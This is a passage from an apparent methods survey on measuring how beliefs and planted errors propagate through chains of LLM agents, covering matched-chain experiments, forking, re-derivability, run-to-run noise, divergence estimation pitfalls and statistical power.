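Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibrated probabilities for each step don't guarantee a calibrated probability for the whole sequence. Multiplying the step probabilities may therefore give an inaccurate estimate of the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

Suppose the intake agent and the summariser each succeed in 50 out of 100 runs, and each reports a 50% chance of success every time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the number of runs in which both succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 50, depending on how much their successes overlap.

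| How the successes line up | Runs in which both succeed |
|---|---|
| The agents succeed on the same reports | 50 |
| Their successes are unrelated | 25 |
| Each succeeds only where the other fails | 0 |

The agents might succeed together if both are the same model and clear reports are easy for it. They might never succeed together if half the reports are in English and half in Spanish, and each agent can handle a different language. Intermediate patterns can give any figure from 0 to 50%. In general, for two steps with success rates $a$ and $b$,

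$$\max(0,a+b-1)\le P(\text{both succeed})\le\min(a,b).$$

The range is wide even for reliable agents. If six agents each succeed 90% of the time, multiplying their success rates gives 53%, but the chance that all six succeed could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

Multiplying the two probabilities works if the second is the summariser's success rate *among runs where the intake agent succeeded*. A summariser that is calibrated over all runs doesn't necessarily report that rate, and it may be unable to identify those runs.

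Defining success is also a problem, because the chance that every step succeeds is a different quantity from the chance that the final answer is right. A summariser that faithfully copies a wrong deadline has done its own step correctly, but the decider still gets the wrong date. In other chains, a later agent may correct an earlier mistake, so the final answer can be right even though one step failed.

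Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were related, so they were not independent, as multiplying the steps' probabilities assumes. They propose checking calibration at several points along a run by comparing the model's stated confidence at each point with how often runs with that confidence succeeded. In their experiments, stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the points hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

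## Experiments that introduce a known change and compare matched chains

Beliefs can change along a chain for several reasons at once. Suppose the intake agent in the database example puts the chance of delay at 70% and the decider puts it at 60%. The summariser may have softened the wording, the decider's model may generally give lower estimates for software projects, or the decider may have given an unusually low answer this time. Measuring the ten-point fall doesn't show which of these caused it.

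To test one possible cause, an experimenter can introduce it deliberately and compare the result with a matched chain, which is identical except for that change. If $b_h$ is the belief at hop $h$, the estimated effect of the change is

$$\delta_h=b_h^{\text{changed}}-b_h^{\text{matched}}.$$

In the invented example below, the report in one chain says the team calculated the chance of delay, and the report in the matched chain describes the same figure as a rough guess.

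| Wording in the report | Intake agent | Summariser | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Calculated" | 78% | 72% | 66% |
| "Rough guess" (matched chain) | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| Effect of the wording | +8 points | +6 points | +4 points |

The word "calculated" raised all three estimates, but the estimates fall along the chain with either wording. Someone who saw only the first chain, where they fall by 12 points, might therefore conclude that the word lowered them.

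Subtracting one chain's result from the other's removes the effect of influences that act equally on both. Random variation between runs remains, so the experimenter has to average over many pairs. The result may also not carry over to other settings. As *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains, the same message can have a different effect after a different conversation.

### Slanted comments shown to one agent

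Hsu, Ku and Chen used matched chains in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, the study of recall votes in Taiwan, which covers 32 officials who faced recall campaigns in 2025. Every agent read the same evidence from Wikipedia and the officials' Facebook posts. Each agent then gave a stance on a seven-point scale, a confidence figure and a short reason, which went to the next agent. The researchers rescaled the stances to run from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly in favour), so one step on the original scale equals 0.33.

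Each chain had three agents, drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six line-ups covered every ordering of the three models, and three others used a single model throughout. In some chains, the first agent also read ten social-media comments that mostly favoured recall, or ten that mostly opposed it. In the matched chains, no agent saw any comments.

| Comments shown to the first agent | Effect on first agent | Effect on second | Effect on third |
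|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly for recall | +0.171 | +0.105 | +0.078 |
| Mostly against recall | −0.066 | −0.058 | −0.047 |

The comments in favour of recall moved the first agent by about half a step, and 54% of that effect had disappeared by the third agent. When every agent saw the comments, the effect on the second and third agents was larger by 0.032 on average (p = 0.017). The comments against recall had no statistically clear effect on the first agent alone (p = 0.08), but their effect on the later agents was clearer (p = 0.017). The two effect sizes aren't comparable because the researchers selected the two sets of comments differently.

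A recall vote has no agreed right answer, so these figures measure only how much the models' stated stances depended on the comments.

### Why the effect gets smaller

Hsu and colleagues explain the decline as partial re-anchoring. Each receiver reads the official evidence again and moves part of the way back towards its unaided stance, which is what the same model concludes from that evidence with no comments and no message. If $s_h$ is the stance at hop $h$, $u_h$ is that agent's unaided stance, and $w$ is the share of the distance it moves back, then

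$$s_h=(1-w)\,s_{h-1}+w\,u_h.$$

The unaided stance is the same in the matched chain, so it disappears when we subtract one chain from the other:

$$\delta_h=(1-w)\,\delta_{h-1}.$$

The effect of the comments therefore shrinks at every hop, but comparing matched chains cannot show what the stances are returning to. The effect would shrink in the same way if agents moved towards neutrality or towards an opinion the model tends to express.

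The researchers examined individual handoffs. In 366 of 576, the stance an agent received differed from its own unaided stance. The receiver changed the inherited stance in 42% of these cases and landed exactly on its unaided stance in 22%. On average, it moved 24% of the way back to its unaided stance. Larger disagreements led to larger corrections, which averaged 0.128 when the two stances were one step apart and 0.222 when they were at least three steps apart. This increase was less than proportional, contrary to the paper's description, since 0.128 is 38% of a one-step gap and 0.222 is at most 22% of a gap of three or more steps.

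With $w=0.24$, the formula predicts effects of +0.130 and +0.099 on the second and third agents. The measured effects were smaller, at +0.105 and +0.078. The difference could come from sampling error or from the formula's simplifying assumption that every agent moves back by the same share.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, developed a more detailed calculation of this kind. They ran workflows with and without a planted error and had another model score how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. They used these scores to estimate how strongly each agent responds to errors in its input, then combined the estimates along the workflow to predict the effect on the final output. The predictions ranked the experimental conditions well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, but their average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a 0-to-1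 scale, so they are better for finding the most vulnerable arrangement than for estimating the damage.

Two details complicate the re-anchoring account. Agents repeated the inherited stance in 76% of these handoffs when the sender was the same model and in 53% when it was a different one, although the average disagreement was almost the same. A rule based only on distance would predict similar rates. The prompt also presented each inherited judgement as "for reference only" and told the agent to form its own from the evidence. Some of the re-anchoring may therefore come from following that instruction, and an agent told to continue the previous agent's work might re-anchor less.

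It is also unclear where the stances were heading, because Hsu and colleagues didn't test whether agents returned to their view of the particular official or to their model's average view of all 32. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, suggest that a model's unaided answer is not always the right guess for where later answers will settle. They had groups of three agents diagnose illnesses and revise their answers over five rounds after reading a neighbour's. They used the changes in the stated probabilities to estimate the point that each agent seemed to return to. For Llama-3.1-70B, this point often lay well away from the agents' first answers, and a formula that included it explained 44% of the variation in new runs, compared with about 4% for a formula that used the first answers instead. For gpt-oss-20b, however, including this point made predictions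 of new runs much worse.

### What the next agent receives

Hsu and colleagues repeated the chains with parts of the message removed to find out which part influenced the later agents. The table shows the average difference between the later agents' stances and their unaided stances.

| What each agent passed on | Difference from unaided stance |
|---|---|
| Stance and confidence only | +0.021 |
| Reason only | +0.067 |
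| Stance, confidence and reason | +0.097 |

The numbers had little influence without the reason. But a written reason can also state a conclusion, such as "the recall is justified", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the stance it expresses.

These figures also lack a matched chain for each format. The choice of reference point made little difference for the full message, where the matched estimate is +0.091 and the table's is +0.097. It could matter more for the shorter messages, because removing the reason may change how the models influence one another even when no agent has seen any comments.

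### When the choice of baseline changes the conclusion

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether the order and mix of models affected how much of the comments' influence reached the later agents. When they measured that influence against matched chains, they found no clear difference between the nine line-ups, or between the six orders of the same three models. Both the mix (p = 0.002) and the order (p = 0.001) appeared to matter when they instead measured it against each agent's unaided stance.

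An invented example with two models shows how this can happen. Model A's unaided stance is −0.40 and model B's is 0. Whichever model goes first shifts by +0.20 after reading the comments. The second model then takes a weighted average, with one quarter of the weight on the first model's message and three quarters on its own unaided stance.

| Order | Second agent, no comments | Second agent, with comments | Change from its unaided stance | Change from the matched chain |
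|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| B, then A | −0.30 | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.05 |

The matched chains show that the comments had the same effect in both orders. The effects seem opposite when judged against the unaided stances because that comparison also includes the models' ordinary disagreement, which would influence the second agent even if no agent had seen a comment. That disagreement still matters to an engineer who wants to predict a chain's final stance.

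The study can't rule out an important difference between single-model and mixed chains, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the chain's arrangement "does not matter at all" is too strong. The average effect on later agents was +0.116 in single-model chains and +0.079 in mixed ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.023 to +0.098, and its upper end is larger than the average effect in mixed chains.

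### A wrong name planted halfway through

Zeng's experiment split each chain in two partway through, which is called forking. The weak relay first passed on 40 briefs in each of the five formats for three hops. A program then copied each message and, in the copy, replaced the ticket owner's name with one that appeared nowhere in the brief, such as "Hassan Petrov" for "Felix Okafor". The original and the altered copy each went through three more hops.

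A fork gives both versions an identical history, so the first three hops can't explain a difference between them, though the later hops can still vary by chance. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026), which also forks runs from a shared history, adds a third version in which the researchers make the change and then reverse it. If that version differs from the unchanged one by more than random variation, something other than the intended change may be affecting the results.

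The wrong name was still in the message at hop 6 in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The true name survived in 86% to 100% of the unaltered copies, so the relay copied false and true names about equally well. When the grader had to name the owner from the altered messages, it gave the wrong name in 76% to 86% of cases.

Planting the name didn't detectably damage the other eleven facts, but there could have been a loss of up to 3 percentage points in triples and up to 13 in free prose. Zeng chose a fact that no other fact depended on. An error in the order of the migration steps might do more harm, because other parts of the plan could depend on that order.

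The fork creates a selection problem. The program could replace the name only if the relay hadn't already lost it, which left 164 of the 200 chains. The two copies within each format can still be compared fairly because both came from the same message, but comparing formats is less fair because 37 briefs remained for precise prose and only 28 for triples. If the missing briefs were the hardest to relay, the triples result would look better than it should. On the 17 briefs where the name survived in all five formats, the wrong name persisted in 82% to 100% of chains, so selection doesn't explain the high rates. However, 17 briefs are too few to rank the formats. A name planted in the first message might also disappear more often than one planted after three successful hops.

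Forking also becomes harder when agents act on what they read. Suppose the intake agent writes the wrong deadline and then cancels a server booking because of it. If the experimenter corrects the deadline in the summariser's copy, the booking is still cancelled. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) explains that such an edit measures only the effect of what the agent is shown. To measure the full effect of the error, the experimenter has to fork the run before the error happens.

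### Errors that later agents can correct

No agent in Zeng's chain could have recovered the true name, because none could see the original brief. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested how much access to the original problem helps agents recover from an earlier fault. They use *re-derivability* to mean the extent to which an agent can reconstruct the information it needs from the original problem.

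In their main experiment, four agents solved 120 arithmetic word problems by extracting the facts, setting up the calculation, computing the result and formatting the answer. A program inserted a false step and a wrong answer into the first agent's message. The researchers then showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later agents. Every arrangement had a matched pipeline without the planted error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when none of the later agents saw the original problem and when all three did.

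| Model | Problem hidden, no error | Problem hidden, error | Problem shown to all, no error | Problem shown to all, error | Reduction in the error's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.8 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 9.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 57.5 | 25.8 points |
| Phi-4 | 83.3 | 19.2 | 82.5 | 58.3 | 40.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 13.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 5.0 points |

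With Qwen3-14B, showing the problem to the later agents raised accuracy by 39 points when there was an error and by 30 points when there wasn't, so most of the gain came from making the pipeline better in general. The remaining 9 points, which measure how much less accuracy was lost to the error, could be due to chance, as could the corresponding 5 points with Llama. With Phi-4, the whole gain was specific to the error. In a simpler three-agent pipeline, the reduction in accuracy lost to the error was statistically clear for all four models.

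Bu and colleagues mainly report ratios, which make the recovery look more consistent. After the error, Qwen3-14B kept 37% of its error-free accuracy when the problem was hidden and 69% when it was shown. The 69% is the accuracy after the error, 60.0, divided by the error-free accuracy, 86.7. Dividing by the original pipeline's 56.7 instead gives 106%, as if the error had improved the answers.

Other comparisons suggest that later agents needed the content of the original problem. When the researchers replaced every word of the problem with a blank, Qwen3-14B kept only 22% of its accuracy instead of 69%, so the benefit of seeing the problem came from its content, not from a longer prompt. Giving agents all the earlier messages, but not the problem, didn't repair the damage, because the first of those messages contained the error. Agents added to inspect the work scored 36 to 61 points higher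 when they could see the problem. With the two Qwen models, an inspector without the problem never changed whether an answer was right.

These results all come from one type of planted error and from problems with checkable answers. Bu and colleagues settled on their analysis plan after seeing the main accuracy figures, but the gains in accuracy after an error are so large that chance is unlikely to explain them.

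### Why stances moved back and the wrong name did not

Whether agents could re-derive the information could explain why the two chain experiments differed. Every agent in the recall study had the official evidence and could form its own view of the case. In Zeng's chain, an agent that read "Hassan Petrov" had nothing to compare it with. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they planted factual errors in question-answering workflows. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input all the agents shared, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it was in one agent's input and the others had a clean copy. However, some of those workflows used voting or debate, so the other agents could also have outvoted the one with the error.

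An agent can repeat another agent's error even when it has the evidence to correct it. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave a receiving agent enough evidence to answer a question, then compared its answers with and without a message from another agent. Across five receiving models and five sets of tasks, there were 2,667 cases in which the receiver usually answered correctly without the message. It got 11.1% of these wrong after reading the message. The rate after a wrong message must be higher, because the message was right in many of the 2,667 cases. In 77 of the 82 errors the researchers checked, the receiver had adopted the sender's wrong answer.

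Gong and colleagues also ran a control in which the receiver reconsidered its answer without seeing a message. On database queries, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 17 correct answers after reading the message and only 2 in the control, so reconsidering alone doesn't explain the errors. Instructing the receiver to put the evidence first didn't reduce them. Average accuracy obscures the message's effect because the benefits and harms nearly cancelled out, leaving a change of only −0.6 points over all the cases with evidence.

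The recall study shows the same mixture, since agents kept the inherited stance in 58% of the cases where it conflicted with the one they took unaided. Re-derivability therefore explains why a correction was possible in one chain but not the other, but it doesn't explain the size of the correction.

Access to the evidence may not be the only reason for the contrast. The recall study used commercial models and told them to form their own judgement, while Zeng used a small model and told it to pass on the complete brief. A stance can also move back by a fraction of a step, whereas a name is either right or wrong. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give Zeng's later agents the original brief, with and without an instruction to check it, and withhold the official evidence from the later agents in the recall chain. If access to the evidence is what matters, the true name should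 often return in Zeng's chain, and the comments' effect should fade much less in the recall chain.

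## Repeated runs and the statistics of small differences

Matched chains can differ by chance alone. Suppose one run with the word "calculated" leaves the decider at 66%, and one run with "rough guess" leaves it at 62%. It takes more runs to tell whether the wording caused the four-point gap, because two runs with the same wording might have differed by just as much.

### How much changes when nothing has changed

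Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation for single coding agents. They tested three open-weight models, each with two versions of the software that lets a model act as an agent and at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

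Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. The standard deviation was still 1.0 to 1.8 points, and it was never lower than at the model's recommended temperature. Ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter, so this doesn't show that temperature zero makes scores less stable. At temperature zero a model always picks the most probable token, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, tiny rounding differences in parallel computation can change which one it picks. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

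In a chain, the next agent reads whichever wording such a near-tie produced. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and counted the distinct outputs. The number of distinct outputs was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama-3.1-8B, including harmless rewordings.

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, report results for a chain of twelve agents that each updated a small record according to fixed rules. The error was the total distance from the correct values over the 12 steps. Over 100 trials, the chain's error averaged 2,094 with a standard deviation of 843. Another arrangement, in which four agents proposed each update and a judge combined their proposals, averaged 1,184 with a standard deviation of 952. The chain was clearly worse on average,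 but if the errors were roughly normally distributed, someone who ran each arrangement once would have ranked them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) shows how easily this variation can be mistaken for a finding. Four agents process a list of candidate diagnoses for a patient with a rare disease. The Diagnostician ranks the candidates, then the Verifier comments on the top choice, the Interrogator suggests a follow-up test, and the Narrator writes a summary. The last three agents cannot change the ranking. Chen removed each of these three in turn, reran the whole pipeline on 624 patients, and recorded the change in the share of patients whose correct diagnosis was ranked first.

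| Agent removed | Change with 10 candidates (points) | Change with 30 candidates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | −1.28 | −1.76 |
| Narrator | +2.40 | +0.80 |
| Interrogator | +0.80 | +0.16 |

Every entry would be zero if the Diagnostician always gave the same answer. It ran at a temperature of 0.3, so each rerun produced new rankings. An engineer who didn't know that the rankings changed between reruns might have concluded from the 2.4-point difference that writing a summary harms the diagnosis, and removed the Narrator.

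The net changes also understate how many individual diagnoses changed. When Chen removed the Verifier with 30 candidates, the first diagnosis switched between right and wrong for 57 patients. Since the net loss was 11 patients, 34 must have switched to a wrong diagnosis and 23 to a right one.

### Measuring the noise floor of a chain

Chen's reruns happened to provide a measurement of the noise floor. An experimenter can plan for one by running the unchanged chain several times on each text and comparing those runs using the same measure as in the real comparison. The experimenter randomly splits each text's runs into two groups and treats one group as if it came from the changed chain. Repeating the split many times gives the range of apparent effects that chance alone produces.

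The groups of runs used to measure the noise floor must be as large as those in the real comparison, because averages over more runs vary less. The noise floor also needs measuring at every hop, because noise can build up as each agent reacts to the previous agent's wording, or shrink if later agents return to the same evidence.

Suppose the decider's estimate of a delay has a standard deviation of 6 points between unchanged runs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, so a real effect of 4 points would be invisible in one pair. Bjarnason and colleagues give the usual formula for the number of runs needed in each group:

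$$n\ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, $\Delta$ is the difference to be detected, and the two $z$ values set the risks of a false alarm and of a miss. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, they add up to 2.8. The 4-point effect would need 36 runs of each chain. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs.

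For coding agents with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same formula gives 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point difference and 2 runs to detect a 5-point difference. The formula requires a known standard deviation, and two runs are far too few to estimate it.

Part of the noise may come from the question used to elicit the belief. To measure that part, the experimenter can save one copy of the decider and ask it the same question repeatedly. If the standard deviation is 4 points for those answers and 6 points for answers from complete reruns, the chain itself contributes about 4.5 points, because the variances add ($4^2+4.5^2\approx6^2$). Asking each run's copy several times and averaging the answers would reduce the noise from the question, but only more runs of the chain would reduce the rest.

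### Averaging before or after comparing

Suppose the original belief is 0.7 and two runs of a chain end at 0.9 and 0.5. The mean belief is still 0.7, but the KL divergence, with the original belief as the first argument, is 0.154 nats for the first run and 0.082 for the second, which averages 0.118.

| Figure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean belief | 0 points | Does the chain push beliefs up or down overall? |
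| Mean size of the change | 20 points | How far from the original does a typical run end? |
| Mean KL divergence | 0.118 nats | If 0.7 was correct, how much does it cost, on average, to rely on one run? |

The last two rows are the relevant ones for an engineer whose system runs the chain once per decision. An engineer who can run it many times and average the answers may care more about the first row, since averaging would remove the kind of error shown in the last two.

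The mean squared change equals the square of the average shift plus the variance between runs, so it splits exactly into the two kinds of error. Here it is 0.04, all from variance. If both runs had ended at 0.9, it would still be 0.04, but all from a consistent shift. Running the chain more times wouldn't reduce that shift, but a correction that lowered its answers might.

Random changes in opposite directions cancel in an average belief but not in an average divergence, because divergence can't be negative. A chain whose belief varies from run to run between 0.9 and 0.5 therefore shows an average of 0.118 nats of apparent distortion even when nothing has been deliberately changed. To find out whether a deliberate change increased distortion, the experimenter has to compare the mean divergence with and without it.

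The same choice arises when averaging over texts. If a relay raises the estimated chance of delay for half the projects and lowers it for the other half, the average may not change even though every decision is affected.

### Too few samples and missing answers

Estimating an agent's beliefs by sampling adds another source of apparent distortion. Suppose an agent gives each of four answers with equal probability and is sampled ten times. The sampled shares will rarely be as even as the true probabilities, and their KL divergence from the true distribution will be 0.17 nats on average, even though the agent hasn't changed.

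With $K$ possible answers and $n$ samples, the average is roughly

$$\frac{K-1}{2n}.$$

This gives 0.15 nats for ten samples, which is slightly too low, and 0.015 for a hundred, which is almost exact. An experimenter who took ten samples at one hop and a hundred at the next could therefore report a tenfold fall in distortion even if the agents had not changed.

The problem is worse with the true distribution first, the order that the theory of relays calls for. There is a 22% chance that at least one of the four answers won't appear in ten samples. Its estimated probability is then zero and the divergence is infinite. To avoid this, researchers give missing answers a small minimum probability, called a floor value (which has nothing to do with the noise floor). The choice can determine the result:

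| Floor value | Added when an answer with probability 0.01 disappears (nats) | Average KL for the unchanged agent, ten samples (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.37 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.138 | 1.02 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.184 | 1.28 |

Published floor values are often very small. *Spectral Dynamics of Semantic Drift in Clinical Multi-Agent Language Model Networks* (Banerjee, 2026) uses $10^{-10}$ in a simulation of medical agents that exchange numbers instead of text. Luo and colleagues could see only the 20 most probable tokens in their game of secret choices, so they gave any answer outside that list a log probability of −9999, which makes its probability effectively zero.

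They calculated the divergence between successive turns with the later turn as the first argument. An answer that was missing from one turn and returned in the next with a probability of 1% would have added about 100 nats, or infinity if the software converted the logarithms back into probabilities. Yet the averages they report for commercial models are all below 1. Either answers hardly ever returned this way, or the software handled them by a rule the paper doesn't describe.

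The Jensen–Shannon divergence is much less sensitive. With these floor values, losing an answer that had probability 0.01 adds between 0.002 and 0.0035 nats. Small samples still inflate the divergence, but an experimenter can allow for that by taking the same number of samples everywhere, including when measuring the noise floor.

### Counting questions as well as runs

More runs make a result more precise only for the texts or questions that went through the chain. In the multiple-choice relay experiments, Ao and colleagues report that the single agent was right 90.7% of the time, plus or minus 0.7 points, from 5,973 runs. That margin matches the standard formula for independent observations:

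$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.907\times0.093}{5973}}\approx0.007.$$

But the runs covered only 200 questions, about 30 runs each. If the agent always gave the same answer to the same question, 29 of those 30 runs would add nothing, and the formula with 200 in place of 5,973 gives a margin of 0.040. The real margin depends on how strongly runs of the same question agree:

| Correlation between runs of the same question | 95% margin |
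|---|---|
| 0 (no more alike than runs of different questions) | ±0.007 |
| 0.2 | ±0.019 |
| 0.5 | ±0.029 |
| 1 (always the same result) | ±0.040 |

The coding experiment gives some idea of a realistic correlation. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the 500 problems. If every problem had been equally hard for it, its score would have varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The measured standard deviation was 1.5 points, because the agent reliably solved some problems and reliably failed others. That implies a correlation of about 0.5, though the correlation could be quite different for multiple-choice questions.

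The narrow margin is fine for predicting the score on the same 200 questions, but it is too narrow for a claim about how well the agent answers questions of this kind, which is how readers usually interpret an accuracy figure.

Resampling by question gives a suitable interval without assuming anything about the correlation. The experimenter draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all the runs for each question drawn. The experimenter then recalculates the result, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. When comparing two chains, the experimenter should use the same questions for both in each draw, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel.

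In a separate test of the Interrogator, Chen hid two of a patient's recorded symptoms and checked whether the agent would ask about one of them. Different choices of hidden symptoms gave 1,501 tests from 503 patients, and Chen resampled the patients rather than the tests. The agent asked about a hidden symptom 0.6% of the time, with an interval from 0.1% to 1.2%. Chen's main diagnostic results come from one run per patient, so, as Chen notes, their intervals cover variation between patients but not between runs.

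An experimenter with a fixed budget has to divide it between texts and runs. If there are $Q$ texts with $m$ runs each, the standard error of the average effect satisfies

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\tau^2}{Q}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Qm},$$

where $\tau$ is how much the true effect varies between texts and $\sigma$ is how much the measured effect varies between runs. Suppose both are 10 points and the budget is 600 runs. Using 20 texts with 30 runs each gives a standard error of 2.3 points, and 200 texts with 3 runs each gives 0.8. One run of each of 600 texts would be more precise still, but it would leave the two kinds of variation mixed together, as in Zeng's strong-relay runs.

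Sometimes the unit of analysis should be larger than a single text. Parks and Alharthi used mathematical properties of three communication networks to predict which would perform best, and the ranking by one property matched the networks' order of robustness exactly. They ran 100 trials of each network, but because the prediction is about networks, the sample size is three. A random guess would get the order right one time in six. They acknowledge that three ranks give essentially no statistical power.

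### An audit of the Contagion Tensor

Precise estimates can still measure the wrong thing. *The Contagion Tensor* (Zewen Liu, 2026) proposes a measure of how strongly agents influence one another and audits earlier claims based on it. (This is not the Liu cited for the text-game experiments.) The tensor is a grid of numbers, one for each combination of input type, agent and time step. Each number is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's distribution over a set of answer categories and a uniform distribution. Liu divides the average under a given condition by the average for isolated agents that receive text, and interprets a ratio above 1 as amplified influence and a ratio below 1 as agents becoming more alike.

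The audit found several weak results. In a simulation, agents that received images had an average ratio of 1.40, compared with 0.84 for text. But the simulator contained a module that gave image agents extra noise and bias, and switching it off reduced their ratio to 0.87. One variant of the measure never had a baseline, only a placeholder in the manuscript. Another had published values of 0.00, 8.17 and 11.45 for the same claim, depending on the version of the experiment.

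An early test with a real model gave a text ratio of 3.300 over five repetitions. A later test with 15 repetitions gave about 1.0, and Liu calls the first figure a small-sample artefact. That may be right, but the later test also gave every agent the same persona, while the earlier one used different personas. A further test with varied personas and 30 repetitions gave 0.880, so varied personas alone probably don't explain the high figure. The paper doesn't report a test that changed only the number of repetitions.

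Even the 0.880 is hard to interpret. The agents' communication consisted of software moving each agent's distribution 30% of the way towards the group average. Blending different distributions can only reduce their average distance from uniform, so the procedure itself produces some of the apparent convergence.

The paper's strongest claim is that real images amplify influence between agents. Three GPT-4o-mini agents that communicated and received generated pictures had a ratio of 1.717 (interval 1.700 to 1.733), compared with 1.017 in the text condition. Liu describes the difference as a clean estimate of the effect of images within one model, although the text condition had five agents instead of three.

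More importantly, the experiment lacks a group of isolated agents that received the same pictures. An agent that answers more decisively about pictures than about text would raise the ratio without influencing other agents. The simulation did include isolated image agents, whose ratios with the image module on were 1.48 to 1.55, higher than the 1.36 to 1.43 of the agents that communicated. The narrow interval around 1.717 shows that the result is repeatable, but not whether it reflects influence.

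A variant that compares agents directly with each other would suit the claim better, but the paper gives two sets of values for it in the simulation without explaining why they differ. The values are 1.532 and 1.150 for one image condition. For one text condition, they are 1.018, which suggests no effect, and 0.759, which suggests strong convergence.

### A procedure for a defensible measurement

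The following steps guard against the problems above. They are for an experimenter who wants to know whether changing a chain affects what reaches the last agent.

1. Before running anything, write down the claim, the reference point, the main measure and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
2. Check that the changed part can affect the result at all. If another part can't, such as Chen's Narrator, change it in a few runs as a control. Any "effect" it shows is noise.
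3. Run the unchanged chain a few times on 20 or so texts. Use the results to estimate the variation between runs and between texts, and choose the number of each.
4. Run the changed and unchanged chains on the same texts, alternating between them so that an update to a commercial model affects both equally. Save every message, including those from failed runs.
5. Calculate the measure for each run, average within each text, and only then average over texts. For beliefs, report both the average shift and the average size of the changes.
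6. Report the noise floor beside the result, calculated with the same number of runs and samples.
7. Calculate intervals by resampling texts. If the claim is about models or arrangements of agents, state how many of those the experiment included.
8. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices.

The table lists choices to vary in the last step, with examples of how much each has mattered.

| Choice | Alternatives | Difference it made |
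|---|---|---|
| Reference point | Matched chain, or each agent's unaided stance | In the recall study, the order of the models mattered only with the unaided stance |
| Test of whether a fact survived | Exact wording, or questions answered from the message | The weak relay's spread between formats was 2.2 or 8.7 times the strong relay's |
| Belief question | One estimate, or five weighted estimates | OLMo-2-7B's response to evidence fell by about two thirds |
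| Number of answer categories | 3, 10 or 20 | The ratio for one simulated image condition in *The Contagion Tensor* was 0.88, 1.42 or 2.87 |
| Floor value | 0.001 or $10^{-10}$ | An unchanged agent had an average divergence of 0.37 or 1.28 nats |
| Number of hops | One or six | JSON ranked fourth or second among five formats |
| Failed runs | Leave out, or count as wrong | The three-agent relay's accuracy was 43.5% or about 37% |
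| Unit for intervals | Runs or questions | The margin was ±0.007 or up to ±0.040 |

Some of these reruns need only the saved messages, but a different belief question or a longer chain requires new runs. The experimenter should keep the main analysis chosen in step 1, even if another gives a more striking result, and publish the alternatives beside it. If the sign of the effect depends on the floor value or the number of categories, the experiment hasn't established the effect's direction, even if the interval around any one estimate is narrow.
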